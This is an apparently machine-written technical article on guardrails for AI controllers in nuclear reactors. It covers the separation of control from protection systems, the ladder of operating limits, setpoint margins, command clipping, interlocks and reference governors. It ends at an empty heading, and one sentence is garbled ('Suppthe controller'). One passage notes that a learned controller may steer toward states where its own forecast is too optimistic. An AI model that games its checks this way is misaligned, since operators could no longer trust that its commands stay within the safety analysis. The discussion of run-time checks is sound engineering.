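# Guardrails for AI controllers in nuclear plants: operating limits, command checks, backup control and alarms

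## Reactor control, reactor protection and the limits that separate them

An AI controller in a nuclear plant is a program that learned to control from data or simulation, whereas an ordinary controller follows rules an engineer wrote. It may operate control rods and pumps itself, set targets for ordinary controllers, or advise the plant's operators. A guardrail is any limit, check, fallback or alarm outside the program that keeps the plant within safe conditions. Nuclear plants had guardrails long before anyone proposed AI controllers, because engineers did not fully trust ordinary controllers either. Those existing guardrails determine where any new device has to fit.

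### What a reactor controller does

In a power reactor, neutrons split heavy nuclei, mostly uranium. Each split releases heat and more neutrons that can split other nuclei, and a coolant carries the heat off to make steam for a turbine. Reactivity measures how far this chain reaction is from steady. Power stays constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it.

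The power of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, partly adjusts to turbine demand without any control action. When the turbine draws more steam, water returns to the core cooler and denser, slows neutrons more effectively, and so raises reactivity. The rod controller corrects the remaining mismatch. It compares the average coolant temperature with a target that depends on turbine load, and moves the rods in small steps until the two roughly agree. Other controllers hold the coolant pressure and the water level in the steam generators. In a boiling water reactor, where the water boils in the core itself, the pumps provide much of the power control, because faster flow sweeps steam bubbles out of the core and raises the power.

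Load following means changing reactor power to match the demand for electricity. Each change alters the amount of xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, for many hours, so the controller has to keep compensating. Fission products also continue to release heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction stops. Decay heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of full power and falls to about 1 percent some hours later, so even the simplest fallback, shutting down the reactor, still requires cooling.

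### Why control and protection are separate

A reactor's control system runs the plant in normal operation. The protection system measures a fixed list of variables and shuts the reactor down when one reaches its trip setpoint. Operators call this shutdown a trip, or scram. The protection system also starts emergency cooling of the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes protection systems, but not control systems, as safety-related. Safety analysts do not rely on control systems for any safety function during or after a postulated accident.

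A typical protection system has four channels of sensors and trips the reactor when any two show that a limit has been passed, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods. A trip or a power failure cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core under gravity.

The main reason to separate the control and protection systems is that a single failure could affect both. If both took their temperature from one thermometer and it failed low, the controller would pull rods out to warm the coolant, and the protection system, using the same false reading, would not stop it. Criterion 24 of the design criteria for US power reactors in the Code of Federal Regulations therefore covers "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". Digital equipment makes this separation harder to maintain. The NRC warns in its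 guidance on digital controls that networks, common controllers, power supplies and multifunction display stations can all reduce the independence of systems that share them. An AI controller will probably use such equipment, since it needs data from many sensors and a computer to run on.

Separation also reduces what a plant owner has to prove about a controller. Because the safety analysis does not rely on the control system to stop an accident, the owner can improve or replace a controller without proving that it never fails. This is why a nuclear plant can consider an AI controller of uncertain reliability, with fixed rules remaining on the protection side. However, a fault in the control system can still start a disturbance that the protection system has to end, so a poor AI controller would make the plant depend on its protection system more often.

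Research reactors are subject to looser rules. The NRC's guidance for non-power facilities is based on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating reactor protection from other subsystems. A design that a regulator accepts for a university reactor may therefore be unacceptable for a power plant.

### The ladder of limits

A series of limits separates normal operation from fuel damage, and most of them have legal definitions. In the United States, these definitions are in *Technical specifications*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36). Every operating licence for a power reactor includes technical specifications, which the applicant derives from the plant's safety analysis. For example, the NRC explains that if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications impose that value as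 the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers the same subject in its safety guide SSG-70 (2022), under the name "operational limits and conditions".

| Rung | US legal term | International term | Response on reaching or breaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating range | No category in 50.36 | Range of steady state operation | The control system keeps the variable here |
| Alarm | No category for reactors | Alarm setting | Operators bring the variable back |
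| Limiting condition for operation | Limiting condition for operation | Limit or condition for normal operation | Operators take a permitted remedial action or shut down |
| Trip setpoint | Limiting safety system setting | Safety system setting | The protection system acts, usually by tripping the reactor |
| Safety limit | Safety limit | Safety limit | The reactor must shut down, and restart needs approval |

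The US defines a safety limit as a limit on an important process variable that is necessary to "reasonably protect the integrity" of certain physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The relevant barriers here are the metal cladding around the fuel and the pressure boundary of the coolant system. If a safety limit is exceeded, the owner must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorisation before restarting.

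Limiting safety system settings are settings for automatic protective devices. Where a variable has a safety limit, the owner must choose the setting so that automatic action corrects the situation before the variable reaches that limit, allowing for instrument error and delay.

Limiting conditions for operation fit less neatly on the ladder. The rule defines them as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". Many of them therefore concern whether equipment works rather than the value of a temperature or pressure. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that these conditions generally require all the redundant components of a safety system to be operable, so that the system can still work if any one of them fails. An AI controller that receives only process variables could hold them all steady while the plant breaches a limiting condition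 because a standby pump is out of service.

Other limiting conditions govern process variables, and they deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of AI control. One of the four criteria in 10 CFR 50.36 covers any variable that serves as an initial condition in an accident analysis. Analysts assume that the plant starts within a certain range of power, temperature or rod position, and then show that the trip comes in time. If a controller takes the plant outside that range, the trip setpoint is still in place, but the analysis no longer shows that the trip will come in time. The IAEA says its limits on normal operation serve the same purpose of keeping the assumptions of the safety analysis valid. The protection system is therefore an adequate safeguard against a bad command only while the plant is within its limiting conditions.

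The two lowest rungs have weaker standing in US law. The design criteria require controls that keep variables within prescribed operating ranges, but 10 CFR 50.36 has no separate category for those ranges, and it mentions alarm settings only for plants that reprocess fuel. The newer 10 CFR Part 53 adds a category of "operating limits" for limits whose breach could lead to the failure of a required safety function. This leaves the plant owner to define much of the space in which an AI controller would work.

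### One temperature, rung by rung

The IAEA guide traces a single variable through every level, using a pressurised water reactor as the example. The safety limit applies to the temperature of the fuel cladding. Operators do not measure that directly, so the safety analysis correlates it with the coolant temperature, which they can measure. Each level below the safety limit then uses the coolant temperature instead.

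During steady operation, the control system or an operator keeps the coolant temperature within a band. A change of load or an imbalance in the control system may push the temperature above this band. If it reaches the alarm setting, the alarm alerts operators, who help the automatic systems bring it down. Designers set the alarm far enough above the band that it does not sound at every fluctuation, and far enough below the limit for normal operation that operators have time to respond.

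If the temperature passes that limit too, the operators may still be able to bring it down before the protection system acts. If they fail, or if the control system malfunctions badly enough, the temperature reaches the safety system setting and the reactor trips. The temperature keeps rising briefly after it reaches the setting, because the sensors, logic and falling rods all take time. The designers must therefore place the setting far enough below the safety limit for the peak to stay under it, although some local fuel damage may still occur, according to the guide. The cladding temperature passes the safety limit only in an accident more severe than the plant's design allows for, and a significant release is then possible.

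This scheme already accounts for a malfunctioning controller, and an AI controller adds no new level to it, but it could strain two of the scheme's assumptions. The first is that operators have time to respond between the alarm and the limit. Designers sized that margin for disturbances of familiar speed, and a program that issues many commands a minute might cross it before operators can respond. The second is that coolant temperature is a reliable guide to cladding temperature. Rods pushed partway into a core change where it produces heat, so a controller that found an unusual combination of rod position, flow and power might overheat some of the cladding while the coolant temperature looked normal. Plants have separate limits on rod position and power distribution for this reason, and an AI controller's operating range has to include them.

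There is also an economic reason to intervene before a reactor trip is needed. A trip stops generation, subjects the equipment to a rapid change of temperature and leaves decay heat to remove. A guardrail that turns a bad command into a small correction avoids these effects. The IAEA asks for margins wide enough to avoid "undesirably frequent actuation of safety systems".

### Four roles for an AI controller

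The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, sorts uses of AI in nuclear plants by how much a human remains involved. At Level 1, the program offers insight that does not affect safety or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, the program decides and acts under human supervision, and at Level 4 it does so without relying on human intervention. The NRC expects higher levels to require closer scrutiny. For designing guardrails, it is more useful to sort programs by what they are connected to, because the guardrails a program needs depend on those connections.

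An AI adviser recommends actions, and a person carries them out. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory that combined a fault-diagnosis tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI to give operators a readable account of what has gone wrong. The main guardrail is the operator's check of the advice against instruments and written procedures. The IAEA already asks plants to ensure that spoken or written instructions do not diverge from established procedures or compromise the operating limits, and the same rule could reasonably cover AI advice. The operator's check weakens if the advice is usually good and operators start accepting it out of habit. An automatic check should therefore compare any advice that would change the plant's state with the operating limits before anyone sees it.

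When the program acts as a **supervisor**, it chooses targets, such as a power level for the next hour or a coolant temperature, and ordinary controllers move the rods and valves. It needs bounds on each target and on how fast the target may change. These bounds are not enough, because the plant can reach a forbidden temperature while moving between two permitted power levels. To deal with this, a reference governor forecasts the plant's response to a requested change and accepts, reduces or refuses the request. The ordinary controllers keep their own limits.

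A direct controller, a program that moves rods or pumps itself, has no ordinary controller below it to limit the effect of a mistake. It needs a check on every command before the command reaches the machinery, limits on speed and travel that the program cannot alter, and a simpler, already verified backup controller that can take over at once. It also needs a discrepancy check that compares what the plant did after a command with what the controller predicted. The IAEA guide applies a similar principle to plant staff, advising them to bring the plant to a safe state without delay if it behaves in an unpredicted way.

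**Component of the protection system.** The protection system is the most demanding place to put a learned program. In the other three roles, an independent protection system guards against the AI's errors, but here the AI is part of that system. The NRC classes current protection systems as automation because they follow preset rules. An autonomous system instead learns through training when to act and what to do. Any component of a US plant's protection system must also meet the engineering standards for safety systems incorporated in NRC regulations. Even conventional software is a concern here, because one flaw can disable every redundant channel at once. An IAEA technical report notes that designers often add a separate actuation system of a different kind as a backup. A learned component would need at least that backup, and it would be prudent to let the component trigger additional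 trips but never block or delay one.

### AI control of reactors in late 2026

No commercial power reactor appears to have an AI controller in its control loop. The AI software that has spread among plants finds and summarises documents. Atomic Canyon (2026) made its assistant, NIVA, available to plants across North America in August. By October, most of the 94 US reactors had taken up an offer of AI tools, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). NIVA searches technical and operating records and does not control anything. Direct control has got as far as PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a learned model helped to adjust the power there, while the reactor's own safety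 system could override it. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (2026) describes the laboratory's project to demonstrate an autonomous reactor run by AI. Reactor control is also among the aims of a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy, reported by Larson (2026) in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*. But Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), sees AI as an aid to human decisions and does not expect it to replace the people who run the plants.

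## How a safety limit becomes a setpoint for the plant and for the AI

Engineers calculate the limits in sequence, starting from the damage they want to prevent and subtracting an allowance for measurement error or delay at each step. The method for trip setpoints is decades old and has its own industry standard. The standard does not cover the inner limits of an AI controller, but much of the method applies to them too.

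### From fuel damage to the analytical limit

Fuel in a pressurised water reactor can fail in two main ways when it gets too hot. The centre of a fuel pellet can melt, or the water touching the cladding can turn into an insulating film of steam, which makes the cladding overheat. Engineers call the onset of that film departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). They measure the margin to DNB with the DNB ratio, the heat flux that would cause DNB divided by the actual heat flux. In a Westinghouse method that the NRC accepted in 1986, designers kept this ratio above 1.3 and the calculated temperature at the centre of the fuel below 4,700°F. *Reactor Core SLs*, which explains the core safety limits of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, gives the DNB criterion as at least a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach DNB.

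No instrument measures the DNB ratio directly. Analysts therefore simulate accidents and assume that the protection system acts when some measurable variable reaches a stated value, called the analytical limit. If the simulated fuel survives, the real protection system must act by the time the variable reaches that limit. The NRC's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) calls analytical limits "surrogate safety limits" and applies the same requirements to them as to safety limits.

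The AP1000 accident analysis in Ziesing's *Markup of DCD Revision 18* (2011) assumes that the trip on high neutron flux acts at 118 percent of full power. A separate startup trip is nominally set at 25 percent, but the analysis assumes that it does not act until 35 percent, which leaves 10 percentage points for error.

### Allowing for instrument error

A channel set to trip at 114 percent will trip at a slightly different true power each time, because every measurement contains some error. The limiting trip setpoint is the least conservative setting that still allows for this error. For a variable that is dangerous when high, it equals the analytical limit minus the total error of the instrument channel.

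The current guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which the ISA now lists as reaffirmed in 2025. Under the standard, the figure for each random error must cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. Engineers who have too few measurements for that must use a documented bounding estimate instead. They then combine the errors:

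U = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + B

Here U is the total error, e₁ to eₙ are the independent random errors, and B is the sum of any errors that always act in the same direction or depend on one another. The square root gives a smaller total than plain addition because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once.

As an illustration, take an analytical limit of 118 percent power and three independent errors of 3, 2 and 1.5 points, with no bias:

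U = √(3² + 2² + 1.5²) = √15.25 ≈ 3.9 points

The limiting trip setpoint is then 118 − 3.9, or about 114 percent. Adding the errors directly would give 6.5 points and a setpoint of 111.5 percent, so assuming independence raises the setpoint by 2.6 points of power. The NRC draft allows the square-root formula only where engineers can show that the errors are independent and either follow a normal distribution or lie within one. Drift usually doesn't meet these conditions, so an instrument that may drift by 1 percent in six months gets an allowance of 2 percent for a year, rather than the 1.4 percent the square-root formula would give.

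Half of the errors outside the 95 percent band make the trip early, which is harmless. A channel set exactly at the limiting trip setpoint therefore has at most a 2.5 percent chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit because of measurement error. According to the draft, this figure does not include equipment failures or software errors.

Technicians aim for a nominal trip setpoint, which is usually a little more cautious than the limiting setpoint. According to the ISA, the most common reason setpoints drifted out of compliance was that plants had left too little margin, and some had set them exactly at the limit. At each calibration, technicians also check how far the setting has moved since the last one. The NRC draft recommends a tolerance that covers 95 percent of the changes expected from healthy equipment. A larger change in either direction suggests that the instrument or the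 error calculation is wrong, so it needs an explanation even if it made the trip more cautious.

The draft also notes that it is better to overestimate error when setting a limit and to underestimate it when checking for a malfunction. An AI controller's operating range should likewise allow for large forecast errors, while the discrepancy check should tolerate only small ones.

### Allowing for delay

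Power can keep rising after it reaches the setpoint. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* defines the delay to trip as the time from reaching trip conditions until the rods are free to fall. It then allows another 2.47 seconds for the rods to cover about 85 percent of their travel when the coolant pumps are running.

The simplest allowance for delay is the rate of rise multiplied by the delay. If power in the illustration rises by 2 percentage points a second and the signal takes half a second to free the rods, power climbs another point, so the limiting trip setpoint falls from 114.1 to 113.1 percent. Engineers should subtract this allowance only if the accident analysis has left the delay out. The AP1000 analysts already assume the longest delays after the trip condition is reached, so subtracting the allowance would count those delays twice.

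A lower setpoint adds little protection in very fast events. In the AP1000 startup accident, neutron flux rises so steeply that an error in the setpoint barely changes when the rods drop. Limiting how fast a controller can add reactivity gives more protection in such events than a few extra points of margin.

### From the trip setpoint to the AI's range

Designers already do something similar for ordinary controllers. Before an AP1000 starts operating, they simulate its control systems and choose settings that keep the plant inside its operating window, taking the nominal trip setpoints as given. Where the margin to a trip matters, they assume instrument errors in the unfavourable direction. The plant also blocks rod withdrawal on high neutron flux, which can end a disturbance before a trip is needed. AREVA NP's *Incore Trip Setpoint and Transient Methodology for U.S. EPR* (2007) bases the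 reactor's operating limits, automatic limiting actions and trips on the same two quantities, DNB and linear power density (the power produced per unit length of fuel rod).

An AI controller needs two further allowances, one for errors in its forecast and one for the time its corrections take to have an effect. The table continues the illustration. Only the 118 percent figure comes from a real plant.

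| Level | Power | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118% | Value assumed in the accident analysis |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 113.1% | Less 3.9 points for instrument error and 1 for delay |
| Nominal trip setpoint | 112% | Less a little room for calibration |
| Alarm and rod stop | 106% | Leaves time to act before the trip |
| AI's upper limit, counted down from the alarm | 103% | Less 2 points for forecast error and 1 for lag |
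| AI's upper limit for steady operation | 100% | Licensed full power |

The last row shows that subtracting a margin from the trip setpoint is not enough to set the AI's limit. The AP1000 analysts allow 2 percent above full power for measurement error, and nothing for a controller that targets a higher power. An AI controller holding 103 percent would be well below the trip setpoint, but outside the range of starting conditions for which the analysts showed that the trip works.

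Coolant temperature is a clearer example. For accidents analyzed with errors added to the starting conditions, the AP1000 analysts assume that average coolant temperature can begin as much as 6.5°F above its target. This allowance covers measurement error and the controller's deadband, the range in which it takes no action. If, for example, measurement error takes up 4°F of the allowance, forecast error 1°F and lag 0.5°F, the AI controller may aim no more than 1°F above the target. If it lets the temperature drift further to reduce rod movements, it uses margin that the accident analysis already relies on.

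Forecast error is harder to bound than instrument error. One simple method is to take the worst error in a set of independent trials. This takes at least 59 trials for 95 percent confidence that the bound covers 95 percent of cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But consecutive forecasts in one manoeuvre are not independent trials, and the result holds only for conditions like those tested. A learned controller also searches for commands with good forecast outcomes, so it may favour states in which the forecast is too optimistic. Engineers should therefore add forecast error directly, as part of B, unless they can show that it is independent of the other errors.

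The limits also differ in how often they matter. A trip channel may go years without a real demand, so a 2.5 percent chance of acting late is tolerable. A controller that issues a command every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it worked close to its limit all day and 2.5 percent of its forecasts fell short, it would exceed that limit about 2,000 times. The inner limit therefore needs either a wider allowance or a dependable correction each time. Similarly, a reference governor has to reject more requests as its sensor measurements get noisier.

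An inner limit that is too tight reduces output, and one percent of an AP1000's core power is 34 megawatts of heat. A tight limit also causes needless interventions, which could lead operators to ignore them or switch the device off. A limit that is too loose lets ordinary disturbances reach the trip. The AP1000 must handle load steps of up to 10 percent and ramps of up to 5 percent a minute in normal operation, so the AI's range has to leave room for these. If the allowances leave too little room to operate, the NRC draft on trip setpoints recommends better instruments or more frequent calibration rather than a smaller allowance. That advice is sound for AI controllers too, where the equivalents are a better plant model and a faster correction.

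### Limits that move with the state of the plant

So far each limit has applied to one variable, but DNB depends on several at once. Hotter coolant, lower pressure, higher power and power concentrated in one part of the core all bring it closer. A plant can therefore be within each of these limits and still be close to damage. Designers could set each fixed limit by assuming the worst values of the other variables, but the plant would then lose output whenever conditions were better.

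Westinghouse reactors use a moving limit instead, the overtemperature delta-T trip. Delta-T is the rise in coolant temperature across the reactor vessel, which is nearly proportional to power. The protection system continuously recalculates the delta-T at which it will trip. Leaving out the terms that compensate for delays in pipes and sensors, the setpoint is:

ΔT setpoint = K₁ − K₂(T − T₀) + K₃(P − P₀) − f(ΔI)

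T and P are the average coolant temperature and the pressure, and T₀ and P₀ are their normal values at full power. K₁ is the starting value, and K₂ and K₃ set how strongly temperature and pressure affect the setpoint. ΔI is the difference in neutron flux between the top and bottom of the core. The function f is zero while that difference is small, and lowers the setpoint once the difference grows.

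To find these constants, Westinghouse's engineers calculated the combinations of power, coolant inlet temperature and pressure at which the DNB ratio would fall to 1.3 or the coolant leaving the vessel would boil. They then repeated the DNB calculation for uneven power distributions and tested the resulting trip against five simulated disturbances.

The McGuire plant in North Carolina used a K₂ of 0.0222 per degree Fahrenheit, so each degree of warming lowered the setpoint by 2.2 percent of the full-power delta-T. For example, if K₁ were 120 percent and pressure and flux difference were normal, the reactor would trip at 120 percent at normal temperature, but at about 102 percent if the coolant were 8°F too warm. A delta-T of 105 percent would therefore cause a trip only in the warmer state.

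The AP1000 analysis shows why a plant needs both kinds of limit. When rods withdraw quickly from full power, the fixed trip on neutron flux acts soon, before temperature and pressure have changed much. When they withdraw slowly, the overtemperature trip ends the event later, after both have risen further. An AI controller that gradually pushed the plant the wrong way would resemble the slow case. Its inner limit should therefore apply to the forecast gap between delta-T and the moving setpoint, as well as to each variable separately.

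Moving limits can also fail in ways that fixed ones cannot. In 1991 engineers at Duke Power found that the moving setpoint at its McGuire and Catawba plants stopped falling once the average coolant temperature passed about 597°F and 592°F respectively, although it was designed to work up to 630°F. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991) traces the fault to an amplifier. The company had raised K₂ from 0.0133 and rescaled the circuit in a way that made the amplifier reach its maximum output too early. At 10°F above the temperature where it stopped falling, McGuire's setpoint would have been about 22 percentage points too high. The fault had existed since 1983 at McGuire and since startup at Catawba, and the owner of the Braidwood and Byron plants later found similar conditions at those plants. The NRC's *IN 91-52, Supplement 1* (1992) adds that the speed of the temperature rise matters,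 and passes on a scaling method that accounts for it. A moving inner limit for an AI controller needs testing over its whole range, including during fast changes, and again after every adjustment.

### What accident analysis assumes about the controller

A trip setpoint protects against the accidents that analysts simulated, and some of those begin with a controller failure. In the AP1000 analysis, a fault in the reactor control or rod control system pulls rods out of the core. The analysts simulate a range of rates at which this adds reactivity, and the highest exceeds what the two strongest consecutive banks of rods could produce at 45 inches a minute. The power supply to the rod drives lets no more than two banks withdraw at once. If the drives still enforce these limits on speed and number of banks, no command from an AI controller can cause a faster withdrawal than the analysts assumed.

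These assumptions depend on how a plant controls its rods. NRC review guidance assumes that one or two banks withdraw in a pressurised water reactor, but only a single rod in a boiling water reactor "with current modes of control". It notes that moving rods in groups could change the assumption for boiling water reactors. NuScale Power's *Non-Loss-of-Coolant Accident Analysis Methodology* (2024) likewise treats the withdrawal of a single rod assembly, or the dropping of one or more, as malfunctions of the rod control system.

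A new controller could start events that are not on the list. The AP1000 analysts treat rod withdrawal, a feedwater fault, excess steam flow and dilution of the boron in the coolant (boron absorbs neutrons) as separate events. An AI controller connected to all of these systems could withdraw rods and send in cold feedwater at the same time, and both raise reactivity. The analysts consider a single wrong action by an operator responding to an event, but exclude "thought-process errors" that could lead to several errors at once. A controller with a mistaken picture of the plant would make that kind of error, because its commands would all follow from the same mistake.

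The amount of damage that is acceptable also depends on how often a fault is expected to occur. The AP1000 document classes the withdrawal of a single rod assembly at full power as an infrequent fault, for which its criteria allow damage to a small fraction of the fuel rods. Faults of moderate frequency are not expected to cause any fuel failures. An AI controller that could move assemblies individually might make single-assembly withdrawal more common, and the more lenient criterion would then no longer be justified.

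One reply is that analysts can redo the analysis, and there is precedent for this. The NRC accepted the Westinghouse method for the overtemperature trip only for plants that keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a set band. It also required a new check of the method's assumed power distributions after any change that could affect the actual distribution. By then Westinghouse had already described a way of operating with a looser band in a separate report. An AI controller that followed demand with unfamiliar rod patterns would need similar work. That work would be harder for a learned controller with many outputs, because it can produce an enormous number of command sequences, whereas analysts can bound a rod's speed with one number.

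The other option is to limit the AI controller to adjustments that the existing safety analysis already covers. The rod drives keep their speed limit and their two-bank limit, and feedwater and boron stay with separate controllers. The plant gives up some of the benefit of coordinating everything through one program. For an existing plant this looks like the better choice, because the safety argument then depends on a few fixed bounds rather than on predicting what the program will do. This approach works only if the bounds are set in equipment that the program cannot change.

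### Technical specifications for an autonomous reactor

A reactor that ran with few or no people on site would need such bounds in its licence. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) considered this in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, for a small experimental reactor planned at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They concluded that the technical specifications of a highly autonomous reactor must address safety limits, limiting safety system settings and limiting control settings. 10 CFR 50.36 does not apply limiting control settings to reactors, so regulators would have to extend it or create a new category to cover a controller's operating range.

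US rules also require licensed operators to know of and consent to any action that may affect reactivity or power. Cetiner and Ramuhalli therefore expect designers of highly autonomous reactors to prove significant safety margins for both reactivity and power. The control system would have to take over duties that people now perform under the technical specifications, such as checking equipment and keeping records. To automate startup and shutdown of their own reactor, they preferred a finite state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and transitions, to algorithms that search for the best action. They chose it partly because its mathematical basis gives confidence that engineers can test and qualify it. They also planned to use approved components for safety functions wherever possible.

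Writing an AI controller's inner limits into the technical specifications would give them legal force, but each change would then need a licence amendment. That is awkward for limits that depend on a regularly revised forecast model. The NRC describes a setpoint control programme for trip setpoints in which the regulator approves the calculation method and the plant owner may then revise the values without an amendment. The same arrangement could work for an AI controller's limits if the approved method also specified how to measure forecast error after each model update.

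## Restricting and checking each command before it reaches the plant

An inner limit protects the plant only if a device checks the AI controller's commands against it and changes any that would break it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue for building this device outside the controller. A check that uses only the plant's state and the proposed command does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers need not re-verify it when they retrain the controller. It is also usually simpler to verify because it has no performance goals. But Hobbs and colleagues do not think a check makes up for having no confidence at all in the controller.

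### Clips, interlocks and limitation systems

Hard clipping replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If a command u must stay between −1 and 1, the clipped command is max(−1, min(1, u)). Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clips, such as tanh(u), which approach the limits gradually but alter commands that were already acceptable, changing 0.5 to 0.46, for example. Hard clipping seems preferable for a reactor, because any difference between the controller's command and the delivered one then shows that the controller's command was outside the range.

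A rate limit caps how fast a value may change. With a limit of 5 percent of full power per minute, a request to go from 100 to 60 percent becomes an eight-minute ramp.

An interlock blocks an action while some condition holds, as the rod stop does when neutron flux is high. Some boiling water reactors have a more elaborate interlock that continuously calculates the margin to the fuel's thermal limits, using neutron detectors in the core, and blocks further power increases when no margin remains.

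A permissive is a signal that enables or disables a function according to the state of the plant. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* allows operators to bypass particular trips when plant conditions make them unnecessary. An AI controller should not be able to set permissives, because a wrong permissive could disable a trip, which is more serious than moving a rod incorrectly.

German pressurised water reactors, the last of which closed in 2023, had a limitation system, a layer of automatic actions between ordinary control and the reactor trip. The EPR, a later Franco-German design, has one too. These systems can stop rod withdrawal or insert rods to lower the power without shutting the reactor down. According to the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, limitation functions keep disturbances from taking the plant past its normal operating limits, alert the operators if it does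 pass them, and stop disturbances from growing into the events that the accident analysis covers. Framatome (2025) advertises a load-following controller that can change power by up to 40 megawatts a minute without triggering the limitation system. Avoiding limitation actions would be a useful standard for an AI controller too, because frequent ones would show that it was running the plant too close to its limits.

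The British EPR's protection system is in Class 1, the highest safety class. EDF Energy combines reactor control, surveillance and limitation in a single Class 2 system. Combining control with limitation is reasonable when engineers wrote and tested both, but it would be a poor arrangement for an AI controller, for the same reason that plants keep control and protection separate.

Canada's CANDU reactors have a similar function called a setback. *Reactor Control and Simulation*, by Koclas, describes a version that starts when a calculated power exceeds its maximum and ends only when that power is 5 percent of full power below the maximum. This gap keeps the setback from switching on and off repeatedly near the maximum. Reactor power falls by 0.1 percent a second toward an endpoint of 60 percent, so the full reduction from 100 percent would take 400 seconds.

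Some devices replace the command. In Westinghouse's patent *Method of controlling a PWR so as to prevent overpressurization*, the loss of main feedwater triggers a signal that overrides the normal rod command, whether from the automatic controller or an operator, and drives the rods in at the maximum rate.

### Physical restrictions

A clip is a few lines of code, so it fails if someone enters the wrong constant, an update overwrites it, or the processor running it stops. A restriction built into the machinery can't fail in these ways.

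Suppthe controller can move only a weak control rod, one that adds just 0.05 percent reactivity when fully withdrawn. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed, meaning that fission products release them seconds or minutes later. While reactivity stays well below that fraction, the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons and cannot grow quickly. If the weak rod suddenly left a steady core, power would jump by a factor of 0.65/(0.65 − 0.05), or about 8 percent. It would then double in a little over a minute and a half if nothing counteracted it, which leaves the protection system ample time to act. This limit holds for every command the controller could send, including one from a corrupted program or an intruder, whereas a software limit on commands holds only while the software works.

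A weak rod could trim the power, but it could not offset the large changes in xenon that follow a deep power reduction, so operators or an ordinary controller would have to move stronger rods. A rod's effect also depends on the fuel's age and the positions of nearby rods, and several weak rods together can have as much effect as a strong one. Engineers would therefore need to measure the combined effect of everything the AI controller can move, and repeat the measurement as the core ages.

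Fixed restrictions, whether physical or in software, are also limited because they take little or no account of where the plant is heading. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is still in what they call the constraint set, the states that break no rule at present. But it is outside the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid breaking one, because it can no longer stop in time. A reactor can get into a similar position. Coolant takes time to carry heat around its circuit, so a temperature may keep moving toward its limit for minutes after the power has stopped changing. A check therefore has to forecast the temperature to keep the reactor out of that position.

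### How a reference governor works

A reference governor makes such a forecast for each setpoint that an AI supervisor requests. At each time step k it calculates:

v(k) = v(k−1) + κ(r(k) − v(k−1))

Here r(k) is the requested setpoint, v(k−1) is the last setpoint the governor passed to the ordinary controllers, and v(k) is the one it passes on now. The number κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1. The governor applies the whole requested change if κ is 1, none of it if κ is 0, and part of it otherwise. It uses the largest κ that passes a forecast test.

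To test a new setpoint, the governor starts from the plant's present state and uses a plant model to forecast what would happen if the setpoint stayed constant. The setpoint passes if every constrained variable stays within its limits throughout the forecast. The admissible set is the set of all combinations of plant state and constant setpoint that pass.

In principle, the forecast has to run forever. Engineers can use a long but finite forecast instead if they make the limit on the final steady value slightly tighter than the real one, as *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) explains. The method assumes that the ordinary controllers already keep the plant stable and that the governor has accurate information about the plant's state.

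Suppose a temperature may fall no more than 1.5°C below its full-power value. Each percentage point of power reduction eventually lowers the temperature by 0.05°C, and in each time step the temperature moves half the remaining distance to its final value. The last accepted setpoint is 74 percent power, the temperature is now 1.0°C below its full-power value, and the AI controller requests 66 percent.

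At 66 percent power, the temperature would end up 34 × 0.05 = 1.7°C below its full-power value. The forecast is 1.35°C below after one step and 1.525°C after two, so the request fails at the second step. A check of the present temperature, or of the next step alone, would have let it through. At 70 percent the final value is 1.5°C below, and the forecast runs 1.25, 1.375, 1.44 and so on without passing the limit. This gives κ = 0.5:

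v(k) = 74 + 0.5(66 − 74) = 70 percent

If the AI controller keeps requesting 66 percent, the governor keeps the setpoint at 70 percent. As long as the model is correct and does not change, the governor can always safely hold the last accepted setpoint, because that setpoint has already passed a test covering all future time.

### The Argonne simulations

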